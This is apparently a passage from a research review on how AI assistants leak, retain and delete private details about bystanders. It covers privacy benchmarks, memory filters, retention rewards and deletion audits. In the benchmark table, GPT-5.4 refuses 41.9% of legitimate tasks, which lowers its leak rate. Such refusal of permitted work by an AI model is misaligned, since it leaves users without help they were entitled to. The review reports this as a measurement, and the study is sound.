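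The most recent models also fail on difficult cases. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 936 office and travel tasks. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software around it. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99% of the tasks and leaked in 94.4%. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked.

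In their breakdown by type of information, agents leaked on average 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected but 84.7% of the personal preferences. They were also relatively careful with medical information. An assistant might therefore protect the word "oncology" and still mishandle the resignation, which looks like an ordinary office message apart from the request to keep it secret.

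### Penalizing silence as well as leaks

An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to do anything, so a fair test also has to check whether it shared what it should. Goel and Gurevych built this into *Capable but Careless*. Each of their 117 scenarios specifies the contents of the user's apps, a request, a recipient, a list *S* of items the agent must share and a list *N* of items it must not. If *a* is what the agent sends, then

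*task completed: S ⊆ a*

*leak: N ∩ a ≠ ∅*

The agent completes the task only if it includes every item in *S*, and a single item from *N* counts as a leak. A text-matching program and a language model both check the output, so paraphrases count too. Goel and Gurevych also calculate leakage among the scenarios the agent didn't refuse, by dividing the leak rate by one minus the refusal rate. Five of the 15 agents show why this matters:

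| Agent | Completed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.4 had a low leak rate partly because it refused so often. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better at choosing what to include, which shows that a model can be both useful and discreet on these tasks. It did worst with information next to what it needed, such as a neighboring calendar entry, and leaked in 6 of the 18 scenarios of this kind. Maya's screenshot is another example of this situation.

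Goel and Gurevych also had two agents operate the apps through a live screen. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff into an update for a colleague. The samples are small, but they suggest the better scores on structured text may not carry over to real computer use.

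### Asking the right question

Some of these failures happen even though the model can make the judgment. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Average leakage in scenarios the agents didn't refuse fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while task completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A general request to respect privacy does much less. In Wang and Zhang's tests, it reduced average leakage from 46.8% to 43.0%.

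Wang and Zhang had more success with a second model that checked each piece of information before the agent sent it. They tried three versions of this check. Checking whether the detail identified someone other than the user reduced leakage to 26.5%. Checking whether the task needed the detail, which closely matches data minimization, reduced it to 19.7%. Checking whether the detail was appropriate to share with this recipient for this purpose, which closely matches contextual integrity, reduced it to 17.8%. The agents' answers stayed about as helpful in each case.

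The first question did worst partly because it leaves the user's own secrets unprotected. The other two differed only slightly, and the last may have had an advantage because PrivacyLens's scenarios are based on contextual integrity. For an engineer, making the model consider each item separately seems to matter more than which of the two theories the question comes from.

The model also needs the task as context. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private items from finished drafts without that context, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task completion also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. A memory writer has a similar limitation because it has no access to later tasks.

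### Sharing is not retention

All of these tests score what a model shares or says about sharing, and none measures what it keeps. An agent could send Nora a discreet update and then save every private item it had read without changing its score. CIMemories involves memory, but it tests only how the model uses what is already stored.

There is a little direct evidence on retention. In *AgentTell* (2026), browser agents recorded a secret, such as the user's occupation, in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it and in 25.5% when it didn't. The agents were clearly selective, but when they did record a secret the task didn't require, it leaked in 84.8% of cases.

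In *AdaMem* (Wang, 2026), an assistant learned from feedback what its user wanted it to remember. Even when the feedback improved the assistant's written policy, the model rejected only about a fifth of the distractors in the test, so applying the policy was evidently harder than knowing it.

The closest thing to a retention test comes from Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*. They wrote 96 one-sentence facts, divided into twelve categories, and twelve rules that each prohibited one category, such as "Do not retain the user's health information". They tested every fact under every rule. Each fact was permitted under eleven rules and prohibited under one, so a system couldn't do well by avoiding anything that sounded sensitive.

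Without a filter, the memory system kept all the permitted facts and could have kept every prohibited one. When a language model enforced the rule before storage, the system kept at most 15 of the 96 prohibited facts but lost 164 of the 1,056 permitted ones. That is roughly 84% accuracy on both kinds of fact, which is encouraging for a filter applied before storage. But the task was much easier than handling Maya's screenshot, because the user stated the rule, each fact stood alone in a sentence, and the system didn't have to work out whom a detail concerned or on what terms that person had shared it.

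### What a retention test would need

A test of what a model remembers about bystanders could start with *planted records*, invented personal details that the tester puts in emails, calendars and screenshots. Jarin and colleagues used unusual values for the details they gave to commercial assistants, so that a later mention could only have come from memory. A bystander test should also use unusual values, but for details the user never mentions. The user would ask for something ordinary, like a dinner booking, and give no instructions about memory.

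Each detail should appear in two versions, one that the assistant should forget and one that it should keep. Otherwise an assistant could pass by blocking whole topics. Maya's screenshot could supply these pairs:

| Detail | Version to forget | Version to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's allergy | He asks that nobody keep a note of it | He agrees to a note for team meals |
| Priya's Wednesdays | Her calendar shows "oncology follow-up" | She asks Maya not to book her late on Wednesdays |
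| The sister's number | She has borrowed a phone for the evening | It is her new number, and Maya agrees to save it |
| The resignation | The colleague shares it in confidence | He has announced it, and Maya wants help planning the handover |

These versions avoid cases where the main views disagree, such as an allergy that Tom mentioned without saying anything about notes. A test could include such cases but should report them separately. Even in less disputed cases, people don't always share a benchmark's assumptions. A human annotator who checked a sample of Guo and colleagues' labels disagreed with about 6% of the decisions to protect a detail. For example, the annotator thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences.

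The tester would then open a new session without the first conversation in context. The assistant also must not have access to the original calendar and messages, because it could reread Priya's entry instead of remembering it. Some requests, such as booking another team meal, should depend on the details worth keeping. Others, such as choosing someone to lead a long project, should give the assistant a reason to use details it should have forgotten. The tester should also inspect the memory store where possible, since an assistant can keep a detail without mentioning it.

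An assistant shouldn't get credit for forgetting the calendar entry if it never read it. Goel and colleagues handle a similar problem in their deletion test by counting a success only if the system was shown to know the fact beforehand. For bystanders, it would be better to check whether the assistant knows the fact in a duplicate of the first session, because asking about Priya's appointment in the real one could prompt the assistant to save it.

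The score needs two parts. Let *F* be the planted details that the assistant should forget, *K* those it should keep, and *M′* the details that it can still recover from its memory store:

*kept too much = |F ∩ M′| / |F|*

*lost what was needed = |K \ M′| / |K|*

The tester should separately report the share of unwanted details that an assistant keeps and the share of useful details that it loses. An assistant that saves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one that saves nothing does the reverse, so a single average would give both of them 50%. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures unnecessary use of private data alongside the quality of personalization, though only for the user's own details.

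Summaries make scoring harder. The note "No late meetings for Priya on Wednesdays" keeps what she asked for, while "Priya has medical appointments on Wednesdays" adds a reason she didn't give. Each planted record therefore needs a stated limit on how much detail a note may keep, and a note that exceeds it should count as keeping too much even if it uses none of the original words.

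## Building and training selective retention

A developer who wants Maya's assistant to keep Tom's allergy and drop Priya's diagnosis can train the model in advance, or can intervene before the model sees the screen, when the system writes a note, while the note is in storage, or when the assistant retrieves it. Removing the diagnosis before the model sees the screen protects Priya from more people, because it then can't end up in the memory store or the provider's logs. But mistakes made at that point are harder to correct, because no later step can recover a detail that the model needed and never saw.

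### Before the model sees the screen

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's device and cuts down the agent's view of the screen before a remote model receives it. The program works on the *accessibility tree*, a structured list of a page's buttons, headings and text that screen readers also use.

For each element, a local model predicts two scores from 0 to 10. *Sensitivity* is how risky the content would be to reveal, whatever the task. *Necessity* is how much the current task needs it. A fixed rule then decides what to send:

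- If necessity is below 1, the program removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, it keeps the element but replaces the sensitive content with a placeholder.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is below 5, it sends the element unchanged.

During training, some mistakes cost more than others. Each error in the necessity score has the weight

*1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10)*

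where *s* and *n* are the element's correct sensitivity and necessity, and *λ* sets the size of the extra cost. With *λ* = 1, an error about a verification code that the task doesn't need (*s* = 10, *n* = 0) costs twice as much as an equal error about a harmless heading (*s* = 0). The model therefore learns to be most careful with content that is both sensitive and irrelevant.

Yu and colleagues tested MINIM on 662 page-task pairs, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages with added invented codes, password prompts and notifications. The reduced view kept 94.9% of the elements the task needed and 99.3% of the needed buttons and other controls. It exposed 10.1% as much irrelevant sensitive content as the full tree. When general-purpose language models produced the two scores instead, exposure was between 19% and 31%, and the largest model did worst.

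The rule would suit Priya's calendar entry, which is both necessary and sensitive. A placeholder could hide the title and leave the blocked time visible, if the calendar lists them separately. But Tom's allergy is also necessary and sensitive, so the remote model would receive a placeholder where it needed the word "peanut". Placeholders work badly for facts the model has to reason about, unlike a code that software only has to copy into a box. A dinner-booking assistant would need an exception for such facts.

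The leakage measure can't show how much the placeholders help, because it counts only content the task didn't need. When Yu and colleagues left necessary sensitive content fully visible, measured leakage barely changed, from 10.10% to 10.14%. They also measured which elements remained, but not whether an agent could then finish the task.

Shen and colleagues did check this for CAPED, their system for phone screenshots. A local model first turns the user's request into a list of what the task needs, such as a particular person's messages in a particular app. CAPED then applies a default for the type of screen. For example, it masks the images in a photo gallery and shows everything on a settings page. Finally, it unmasks the elements that match the list.

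In 28 tasks with planted private details, CAPED reduced a weighted leakage score for successful runs from 0.766 to 0.268. Hiding private text alone reduced it only to 0.752. But the agent completed 64 of 116 ordinary Android tasks with CAPED, compared with 77 without it. Many users would turn off a feature that reduced the number of tasks they completed by a sixth, and bystanders would then lose the protection too. CAPED also treats unrecognized types of screen as public, so it might show everything in an unfamiliar medical app.

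### A separate bar for each kind of note

The write gate is the next place to make retention selective. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studies a write gate in a memory system at Meta that builds an initial profile from a user's existing content. The system extracts short statements about the user, each with a category and a confidence score, and by default saves them all.

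One obvious improvement is to save only statements above a certain confidence. But Owolabi and colleagues found that reliability varied by category. Among 4,715 statements about 100 invented people, the source supported 77.9% of statements about values and beliefs and 96.2% of the rest. They therefore set a stricter bar for values alone. In general terms, the system saves statement *i* only if

*confidence(i) ≥ τ(category of i)*

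where *τ* is the minimum confidence for that category. They chose the bar on some of the invented people and tested it on others:

| Rule | Saved statements that the source supports | Source facts covered (estimate) | Statements saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 92.2% | 85.3% | 100% |
| One bar for all categories | 93.8% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| Stricter bar for values only | 96.0% | 83.3% | 80.3% |

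The separate bar removed more errors and lost far fewer useful facts, although both rules saved about the same number of statements. The absolute figures are less certain because a language model judged whether the source supported each statement. On a subset of the statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 84% of those about values and GPT-5 accepted 62%.

This method targets accuracy, so it would do little for Priya as it stands. Her calendar shows an oncology follow-up on Wednesday, and the system would save that with high confidence. The gate would be more useful against the inference that Priya has cancer, which the calendar doesn't establish.

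A developer could add a category for statements about people other than the user, since the system already uses a separate extractor for each category. But raising the confidence threshold for that category wouldn't be enough. Owolabi and colleagues point out that their method works only if confidence separates good statements from bad ones within the category. For statements about third parties, it often won't, because the system can assign high confidence to a fact it shouldn't keep.

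The new category therefore needs a different test. For an ordinary detail, the gate could require a request from the user or a continuing task that needs the detail. For a health detail or something told in confidence, it could require a record that the person agreed. The gate would still depend on the extractor correctly identifying whom a statement is about, and a statement about Priya that was mislabeled as being about Maya would pass under Maya's looser rules.

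### Placeholders in the memory store

A system can also save a note with the private parts masked. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on the user's device to find private details and replace each with a label such as "EMAIL_1". The company's servers store and search the labeled version. The device keeps a table matching labels to originals and uses it to restore the real values in the reply.

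MemPrivacy sorts details into four levels. Ordinary preferences are at the lowest level and stay visible. Above them are details that identify someone, then details that could cause serious harm, such as health records, and finally passwords and other credentials. The user can choose which of the upper three levels to mask.

Across three memory systems, masking reduced performance on memory questions by at most 1.6%. On the paper's own benchmark for finding and classifying private details, the largest MemPrivacy model scored 86.0 out of 100, compared with 78.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35.5 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a faster tool with eight fixed categories. MemPrivacy has an advantage on this benchmark because it uses the same classification and was trained on similar conversations. On conversations from another source, MemPrivacy scored 94.5, Gemini 86.6 and Privacy Filter 85.3.

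For a bystander, the main limitation is that the system still retains all the information. The company sees "Priya has HEALTH_1 on Wednesday", but Maya's device restores the word "oncology" when the assistant answers her. Masking protects Priya from the company and from anyone who obtains its records, but not from her manager. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey, also warns that someone could infer private attributes from the masked text alone, based on which placeholders appear together.

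As a small change to make the design more useful for forgetting, the device could delete the row for Priya's appointment from its table once the dinner is booked. It could then no longer restore the appointment from the label on the server, although a label reading "HEALTH" beside Priya's name would still reveal too much.

### Expiry dates and forgetting policies

Some details are worth keeping only for a while, so the system also needs a way to remove them. The simplest way is for the write gate to attach an expiry date to the note, such as "delete on Friday". Du describes such fixed rules as predictable and easy to debug, but insensitive to context.

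Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes a more flexible system called the Memory-Aware Retention Schema (MaRS). It records each memory's type, age, source, length and sensitivity, and gives it the score

*(usefulness − λ × sensitivity) / length*

where *λ* sets how much privacy counts against usefulness. The usefulness estimate draws on how recently and how often the assistant has used the memory, how closely it matches current goals, and similar signs. When the store exceeds its size limit, the system can delete the lowest-scoring memories first.

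Suppose the note about Priya has a usefulness of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and *λ* is 0.5. The top of the fraction is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so by the system's estimate the note does more harm than good. But the system deletes notes only when the store is full, which could take years if storage is cheap. A size limit therefore can't replace an expiry date, and Alqithami recommends adding time limits for details about people.

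Alqithami also built a benchmark, FiFA, in which simulated agents with limited memory hold conversations and carry out tasks. It compares forgetting policies such as deleting the oldest memory, the memory unused the longest, or a random one, and a hybrid of several methods. The privacy score is the share of opportunities to violate privacy that the agent did not take. It ranged from 0.722 for random deletion to 0.780 for deleting the memory unused the longest, but the differences across policies were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.485), as Lin and colleagues correctly report.

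Alqithami notes that the simulations contained few opportunities for a violation, so they may have missed real differences in how well the policies protect privacy. The agents also achieved less than 8% of their goals under every policy, so they don't represent a working assistant well. The abstract reports that the hybrid policy scored best overall, at about 0.911, but in the results table it comes last of five policies with 0.589, and random deletion comes first with 0.635. FiFA is therefore weak evidence for choosing any particular policy.

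Deleting the least recently used notes could even keep the note most harmful to Priya the longest. If the assistant retrieved that note every time Maya asked about staffing, each use would postpone its deletion.

### A check at retrieval

Goel and colleagues tested a read gate for notes that remain in the store. A language model examines each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it. Some control is necessary, since one ungated memory system, HippoRAG, gave helpful answers on 94.8% of tasks but leaked private information on 71.7%. The gate reduces helpfulness as well as leakage, but a developer can adjust the balance without rebuilding the memory system.

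How the gate hides a detail also matters. Lin and colleagues describe MemJoin, a test in which a secret emerges when an assistant connects several records. In one memory system, masking the values in the retrieved records cut disclosure from 13.9% of cases to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the shared clues that linked the records cut disclosure to 5.6% and left completion at 19.2%. For Priya, a gate that removes only such links might let the assistant use a blocked afternoon and a medical category separately.

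### Training for contextual integrity

Gates add steps to every task, and each gate depends on a model's judgment. Developers can also train the assistant's model to judge better. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues applied this method to decisions about what to disclose. They first prompted the model to reason about the norms of the situation before responding to the request (*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, 2026), then used reinforcement learning to strengthen this reasoning.

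*It Takes Two* (2026), which reuses their synthetic training data, describes what each example contains. There is a task, a sender, a recipient, a person whom the information concerns, and a set of personal details with labels for which ones the assistant may share. Each example also has one of three transmission principles:

- *confidentiality*, under which the assistant should not share unrelated information;
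- *proportionality*, under which it should share no more than the task calls for;
- *consent*, under which sharing depends on whether the person knows and agrees.

Labels like these make automatic scoring possible. A program can search the model's answer for each labeled detail, adding points for permitted details and subtracting points for the others. A model therefore can't get a perfect score by saying nothing.

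Lan and colleagues report that the improvements carried over from the synthetic examples to PrivacyLens, which has human annotations. This suggests the model learned more than the patterns of one artificial dataset. *It Takes Two* builds on the same labels by having a model explain why each detail is or isn't appropriate to share, then using the explanations as extra context during training.

Both methods train disclosure to a known recipient, but not the decision to write a memory. Other researchers have trained memory decisions, but mostly for a different purpose. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes systems, such as MemAgent and RMM, that learn from feedback which information to put into a memory of fixed size. Du describes another that learns when to store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard. If the reward depends only on success at later tasks, training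 would encourage such a system to save Priya's illness, because knowing about it would help Maya plan her staffing.

*FSFM* (2026) comes closer. It treats forgetting as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent keeps, changes or deletes memories, and its reward combines efficiency, accuracy, security and user satisfaction. The security term could cover some of Priya's interest, but the reward has no separate term for people other than the user.

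Training can also make a model more likely to reveal private information it has already memorized. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on facts that contained no personal information. Afterwards, the models more readily revealed email addresses they had memorized earlier. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of addresses recovered rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. A developer who trains a model to write better memories should therefore use invented screenshots and check afterwards that the model hasn't become more likely to reveal other private information.

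### A reward for retention

A reward for memory writes could use the same sets as the retention test: details to forget (*F*), details to keep (*K*) and details still recoverable from memory (*M′*). The reward is then

*R = U − a × |F ∩ M′| − b × |K \ M′|*

*U* is the number of points the assistant earns on later tasks with the help of its memory. The assistant loses *a* points for each unneeded detail about a third party that it keeps and *b* points for each needed detail that it fails to keep.

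In practice, the assistant won't always know which set a detail belongs to. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that it should forget the detail, and *u* the points that the detail would earn later. Saving the detail earns *u* but risks the penalty *a*, while dropping it risks the penalty *b*. On average, saving is better when

*u − p × a + (1 − p) × b > 0*

The values of *u* and *p* below are invented. The assistant is unsure whether to keep a note of Tom's allergy, because he hasn't said whether he minds. It is fairly sure that it shouldn't keep Priya's entry or the resignation, though the resignation would be the most useful because Maya has to plan for March.

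| Item | *u* | *p* | *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | *a* = 5, *b* = 1 | *a* = 10, *b* = 1 | *a* = 10, *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's allergy | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5, keep | +1.0, keep | −1.5, drop | +0.5, keep |
| Priya's entry | 2 | 0.9 | +0.3, keep | −2.4, drop | −6.9, drop | −6.5, drop |
| Sister's number | 1 | 0.2 | +1.4, keep | +0.8, keep | −0.2, drop | +3.0, keep |
| Resignation | 4 | 0.9 | +2.3, keep | −0.4, drop | −4.9, drop | −4.5, drop |

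The assistant keeps all four items when the penalty for keeping needless details is small. A penalty of 5 gives a sensible result. A penalty of 10 makes it drop everything, including the allergy, unless the penalty for losing something needed also rises.

The resignation reveals a flaw in this reward. At *a* = 5 the assistant drops it only narrowly, and if it were worth 5 points instead of 4, the assistant would keep it. The penalty works like a price, so a sufficiently useful secret is always worth saving. One solution is to give no points for later success that depends on a detail the assistant should have forgotten. Saving is then better only when

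*(1 − p) × (u + b) − p × a > 0*

At *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, the result for the resignation falls from −0.4 to −4.0, and making the resignation slightly more useful no longer changes the decision. But the result for Tom's allergy also falls, from +1.0 to −0.5, so the assistant would drop it. Raising *b* to 3 lifts the allergy's result to +0.5, so the assistant would keep it.

It would be better to reduce the uncertainty. If Tom tells Maya he is happy for her assistant to keep a note about his allergy, *p* drops to nearly zero and the assistant keeps the note under every setting in the table. In Europe, a guess that he wouldn't mind isn't enough for health data anyway. A write gate should enforce requirements like this as fixed rules and leave the trained model to decide the cases the rules don't settle.

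The provider will usually choose *a* and *b*. It can easily measure whether memory helps Maya, who pays for the product, but it has no comparable measure of how much a note harms Priya. Without outside pressure, *a* will probably be too low.

### Forgetting too much

An assistant that forgets too much can also hurt people. Du points out that a missed allergy record could be life-threatening in medical care. It could also be life-threatening when an assistant books a restaurant. Even without a decision to forget, rare details, including important ones, tend to disappear when a system repeatedly summarizes its own summaries. A note about six colleagues' preferences could shrink to "the team likes Italian food" and omit Tom's allergy.

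Developers can prevent a system from discarding too much by setting a minimum amount it must keep. Owolabi and colleagues required their rules to save at least 80% of statements when they chose the thresholds, because a system can make its notes look very accurate by saving almost nothing. An overall minimum would be risky for details about bystanders, since it could force the system to keep some that it has good reason to drop. A minimum only for details the person has agreed to share would be safer. The system could also store these details as separate notes instead of summarizing them.

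For allergies in particular, the assistant could remind Maya to ask about dietary needs before every group booking, so it wouldn't have to rely on memory. This would protect Tom even if the assistant no longer had the note about him, as well as a new colleague whose allergy it had never seen.

### Telling the user what is missing

Maya may rely on a note that doesn't exist, so she has a reasonable claim to know how her assistant's memory works. But a message saying that the assistant had not saved Priya's appointment would reveal the appointment, as would asking whether to save it. In a small team, even "I left out one health detail about a colleague" could be enough to identify Priya.

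The assistant could avoid this by telling every user, when they turn on memory, that it doesn't save other people's health details or confidences unless those people agree. If it gave the same explanation whether or not it had dropped anything, Maya would learn nothing about Priya from it.

A warning about a particular gap is more useful when the gap matters. When Maya books the next dinner, the assistant could tell her that it may not have a complete list of allergies. It wouldn't have to mention whether it had once seen such a list.

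Developers need more detail than users, because they have to find out why the system dropped something useful. MaRS records a reason for every deletion, such as low usefulness and high sensitivity, and CAPED logs each time it reveals a masked part of the screen. Such a log should record the type of information and the rule that applied, without the content or the person's name. Otherwise the log would still contain what the assistant deleted, such as Priya's appointment.

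## Auditing what was kept and checking that deletion worked

A write gate's log can record that the gate dropped a health detail, but not which details the gate failed to recognize. Finding those requires an audit. An auditor can read the memories an assistant has stored for real users, plant invented details and look for them later, or delete an item and search for what remains of it.

### Reading donated memories

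A *content audit* measures what real memory stores contain. A full one has five steps:

1. Users request their data from the provider and donate the export to researchers.
2. The researchers extract the memories.
3. A language model labels each memory, for example by whether it identifies someone other than the user.
4. People label a sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.
5. The researchers correct the totals for those errors.

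The two ChatGPT audits included the first three steps. Dash and colleagues also compared the model's labels with their own on 100 memories, and Garimella spot-checked some results, but both reported the model's counts without adjusting them.

The last step can change the result a lot. The labeler's *sensitivity* is the share of memories about third parties that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of all other memories that it correctly leaves unflagged. If *p* is the true share of memories about third parties, the share that the labeler flags is

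*f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for *p* gives

*p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In Garimella's audit, *f* was 5.8%. He published no error rates for this label, so the rates here are assumptions. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected share is

*(0.058 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.77 ≈ 3.6%*

That would be about 440 memories instead of 703. Roughly half of the 703 flags would be false, and the labeler would have missed about 90 memories that did identify someone else. Other assumptions give very different results:

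| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here. It can't have been much below 94%, though, or false flags alone would have exceeded 5.8%.

False flags can also inflate the share of users affected, since one flag is enough to count a user. At a specificity of 97%, someone with 16 memories, about the average in Garimella's sample, would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. Only 27% of users had any flag, so the labeler's specificity may have been higher than 97%, or many users may have had only a few memories.

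The agreement rates that Dash and colleagues measured can't replace these two numbers. A random sample of 100 memories would also be too small, because only about four of them would identify someone else. It would be better to check a few hundred flagged and a few hundred unflagged memories separately. If people confirmed half of the flags and found a third party in one of every 130 unflagged memories, the estimate would be 0.058 × 0.5 + 0.942 / 130, which is again about 3.6%.

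### What an export leaves out

Careful labeling can't correct for memories that are missing from the export. Dash and colleagues identified memories by searching for messages from ChatGPT's memory tool that contained a fixed phrase. This works only if saving a memory always leaves a message in the chat. ChatGPT's newer background process may leave none, so an export could include every conversation and still omit the summary the assistant uses.

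Content audits also intrude on the people they are meant to protect. Maya can agree to donate her memories, but the researchers would then read about Priya, who hasn't agreed. Both audits used OpenAI models to label the memories. OpenAI already had that data, but using the same method on Claude's memories would send details of Priya's appointment to a second company.

A labeler that ran on the donor's own computer and reported only totals would avoid most of this, although someone would still have to read a sample to measure its errors. Garimella published his code but cannot share the donated data for privacy reasons, so other researchers cannot recheck his labels, though they can repeat the audit on new donors.

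### Planting details and looking for them

A *planted-record test*, like the retention test based on Maya's screenshot, avoids exposing real bystanders because the people in it are invented. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) used three invented secrets in each of 500 chat histories. An auditor can make the result more certain by adding matching accounts with the same tasks but no planted details. If a detail turns up only in the accounts where it was planted, the assistant must have retained it from the planted material.

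Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent trials and finds no retained detail. That doesn't prove the retention rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

*r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 300 clean trials, *r* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Thirty clean trials would only show that it is below about 10%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even at 1%, an assistant that processed a million similar screenshots a day could keep details from 10,000 of them.

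The limit applies only to material similar to what was tested. Results from 300 English calendar screenshots are weak evidence of how the assistant handles German emails or recorded meetings. The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor made the 300 screenshots from ten layouts, and the assistant handled each layout the same way every time, the test would effectively contain ten trials, and the limit would be 26%.

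The auditor also has to be able to recognize a retained detail. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily a scoring program can miss one. In one test, the program gave two models a leak score of zero, although the secret appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one model and 78 of 104 from the other, because the prompt had asked for the answer in one format and the program looked for another. Auditors should therefore keep the full replies and search them directly. If a check catches only 80% of retained details, finding none in 300 trials puts the rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%.

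### Why deleting a chat may not be enough

Suppose Maya finds out that her assistant has seen Priya's appointment and deletes the chat. By then, the assistant may have used the chat to write other things. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives a precise definition of what a full deletion has to cover. A *source* is something the agent received, such as a message or a screenshot. The *lineage* of a stored item is the record of which earlier items the agent made it from. If *Φ* is the set of items to delete, its *lineage closure* is

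*Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}*

*Anc(o)* contains everything that item *o* came from, directly or through other items. The closure is therefore the original items plus everything made from them.

In Maya's case, the source *s* is the screenshot. That evening, the assistant writes a summary of the day, *r*, and a separate note, *f*, that Priya has medical appointments on Wednesdays. On Friday, it uses the summary to update a weekly profile, *w*. The closure of *s* is {*s*, *r*, *f*, *w*}, and deleting the chat removes only *s*.

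Some agents also write *skills*, reusable instructions based on past work. Maya's assistant might use the profile to write a project-planning skill that includes the line "give Priya short assignments". That skill belongs to the closure too, but searching the store for "oncology" wouldn't find it because it doesn't mention an appointment or an illness.

### Testing a deletion

A *deletion test* checks whether the item and its effects are gone:

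1. Show a detail to one test account, and something neutral to a matching account.
2. Let both accounts build summaries, profiles and skills.
3. Delete the original item.
4. Search every part of the store that the auditor can open, and question both accounts in new sessions.
5. Give both accounts tasks that the detail could influence, and compare the results.

Saleh and colleagues ran the first four steps with 200 invented profiles. After the deletion, a single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of cases, and in 64% of cases for a second set of profiles with unfamiliar wording. The matching accounts, which had never been given the secrets, revealed none. When the system removed or rebuilt every summary that came from the deleted item, the questions recovered nothing.

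These percentages don't indicate how often commercial assistants fail, because the models were small and the summaries in the main test copied their sources word for word, so the secret was certain to survive there. But in another test, three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the secrets even when the store held only the separate parts of each secret and a rule for combining them.

Real secrets are usually scattered less neatly. *MemCut* (2026) contains 456 secrets, with their supporting evidence marked, in episodes about work, family and social life. Deleting the message that disclosed a secret made the assistant much less likely to reveal it in normal use. But even after the deletion of ten more messages chosen by a language model, a reader with access to the remaining evidence could still recover between 39% and 76% of the secrets. The main difficulty was finding the related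 messages. An auditor who only asked the assistant questions could therefore conclude that a secret was gone while the evidence for it was still in the store.

Asking the questions can also undo the deletion. Saleh and colleagues found 76 secrets that their main model had recovered after deletion. When they let the model save what it had recovered, it revealed all 76 in a new session, compared with 64 when they didn't. The effect was smaller or absent in the other two models. To be safe, auditors should question a disposable copy of the account.

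The fifth step is needed for things like the skill about short assignments. The auditor could ask each account 100 times to choose someone to lead a long project. In an invented example, the account that had seen the appointment picks Priya 12 times, and the matching account picks her 30 times. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, so the deleted entry is probably still influencing the assistant.

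### Asking the assistant to forget

Many users would tell the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 long, invented conversations, using six memory systems and a model that had the whole conversation in its context. Each conversation had a second version without the requests, so a system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it would otherwise have remembered it.

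None of the six systems passed more than 2 of the 135 deletion requests, and most passed none. To pass, a system had to withhold the fact under five kinds of trick question, still answer questions about unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar facts. On plain questions, the systems forgot between 7% and 54% of what they should have. Developers build these systems into agents, so the results don't directly apply to the delete buttons in ChatGPT or Claude.

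Often a request to forget something didn't change what was stored. One system had no way to delete anything and saved "please forget this" like any other message. Others deleted too much, as when LangMem removed a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. Corrections seemed to work better, since the systems usually gave the new value when asked, but trick questions often brought back the old one. If Maya corrected "Priya has cancer" to "Priya had a routine check", the false statement could still be in memory.

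### Missing lineage records

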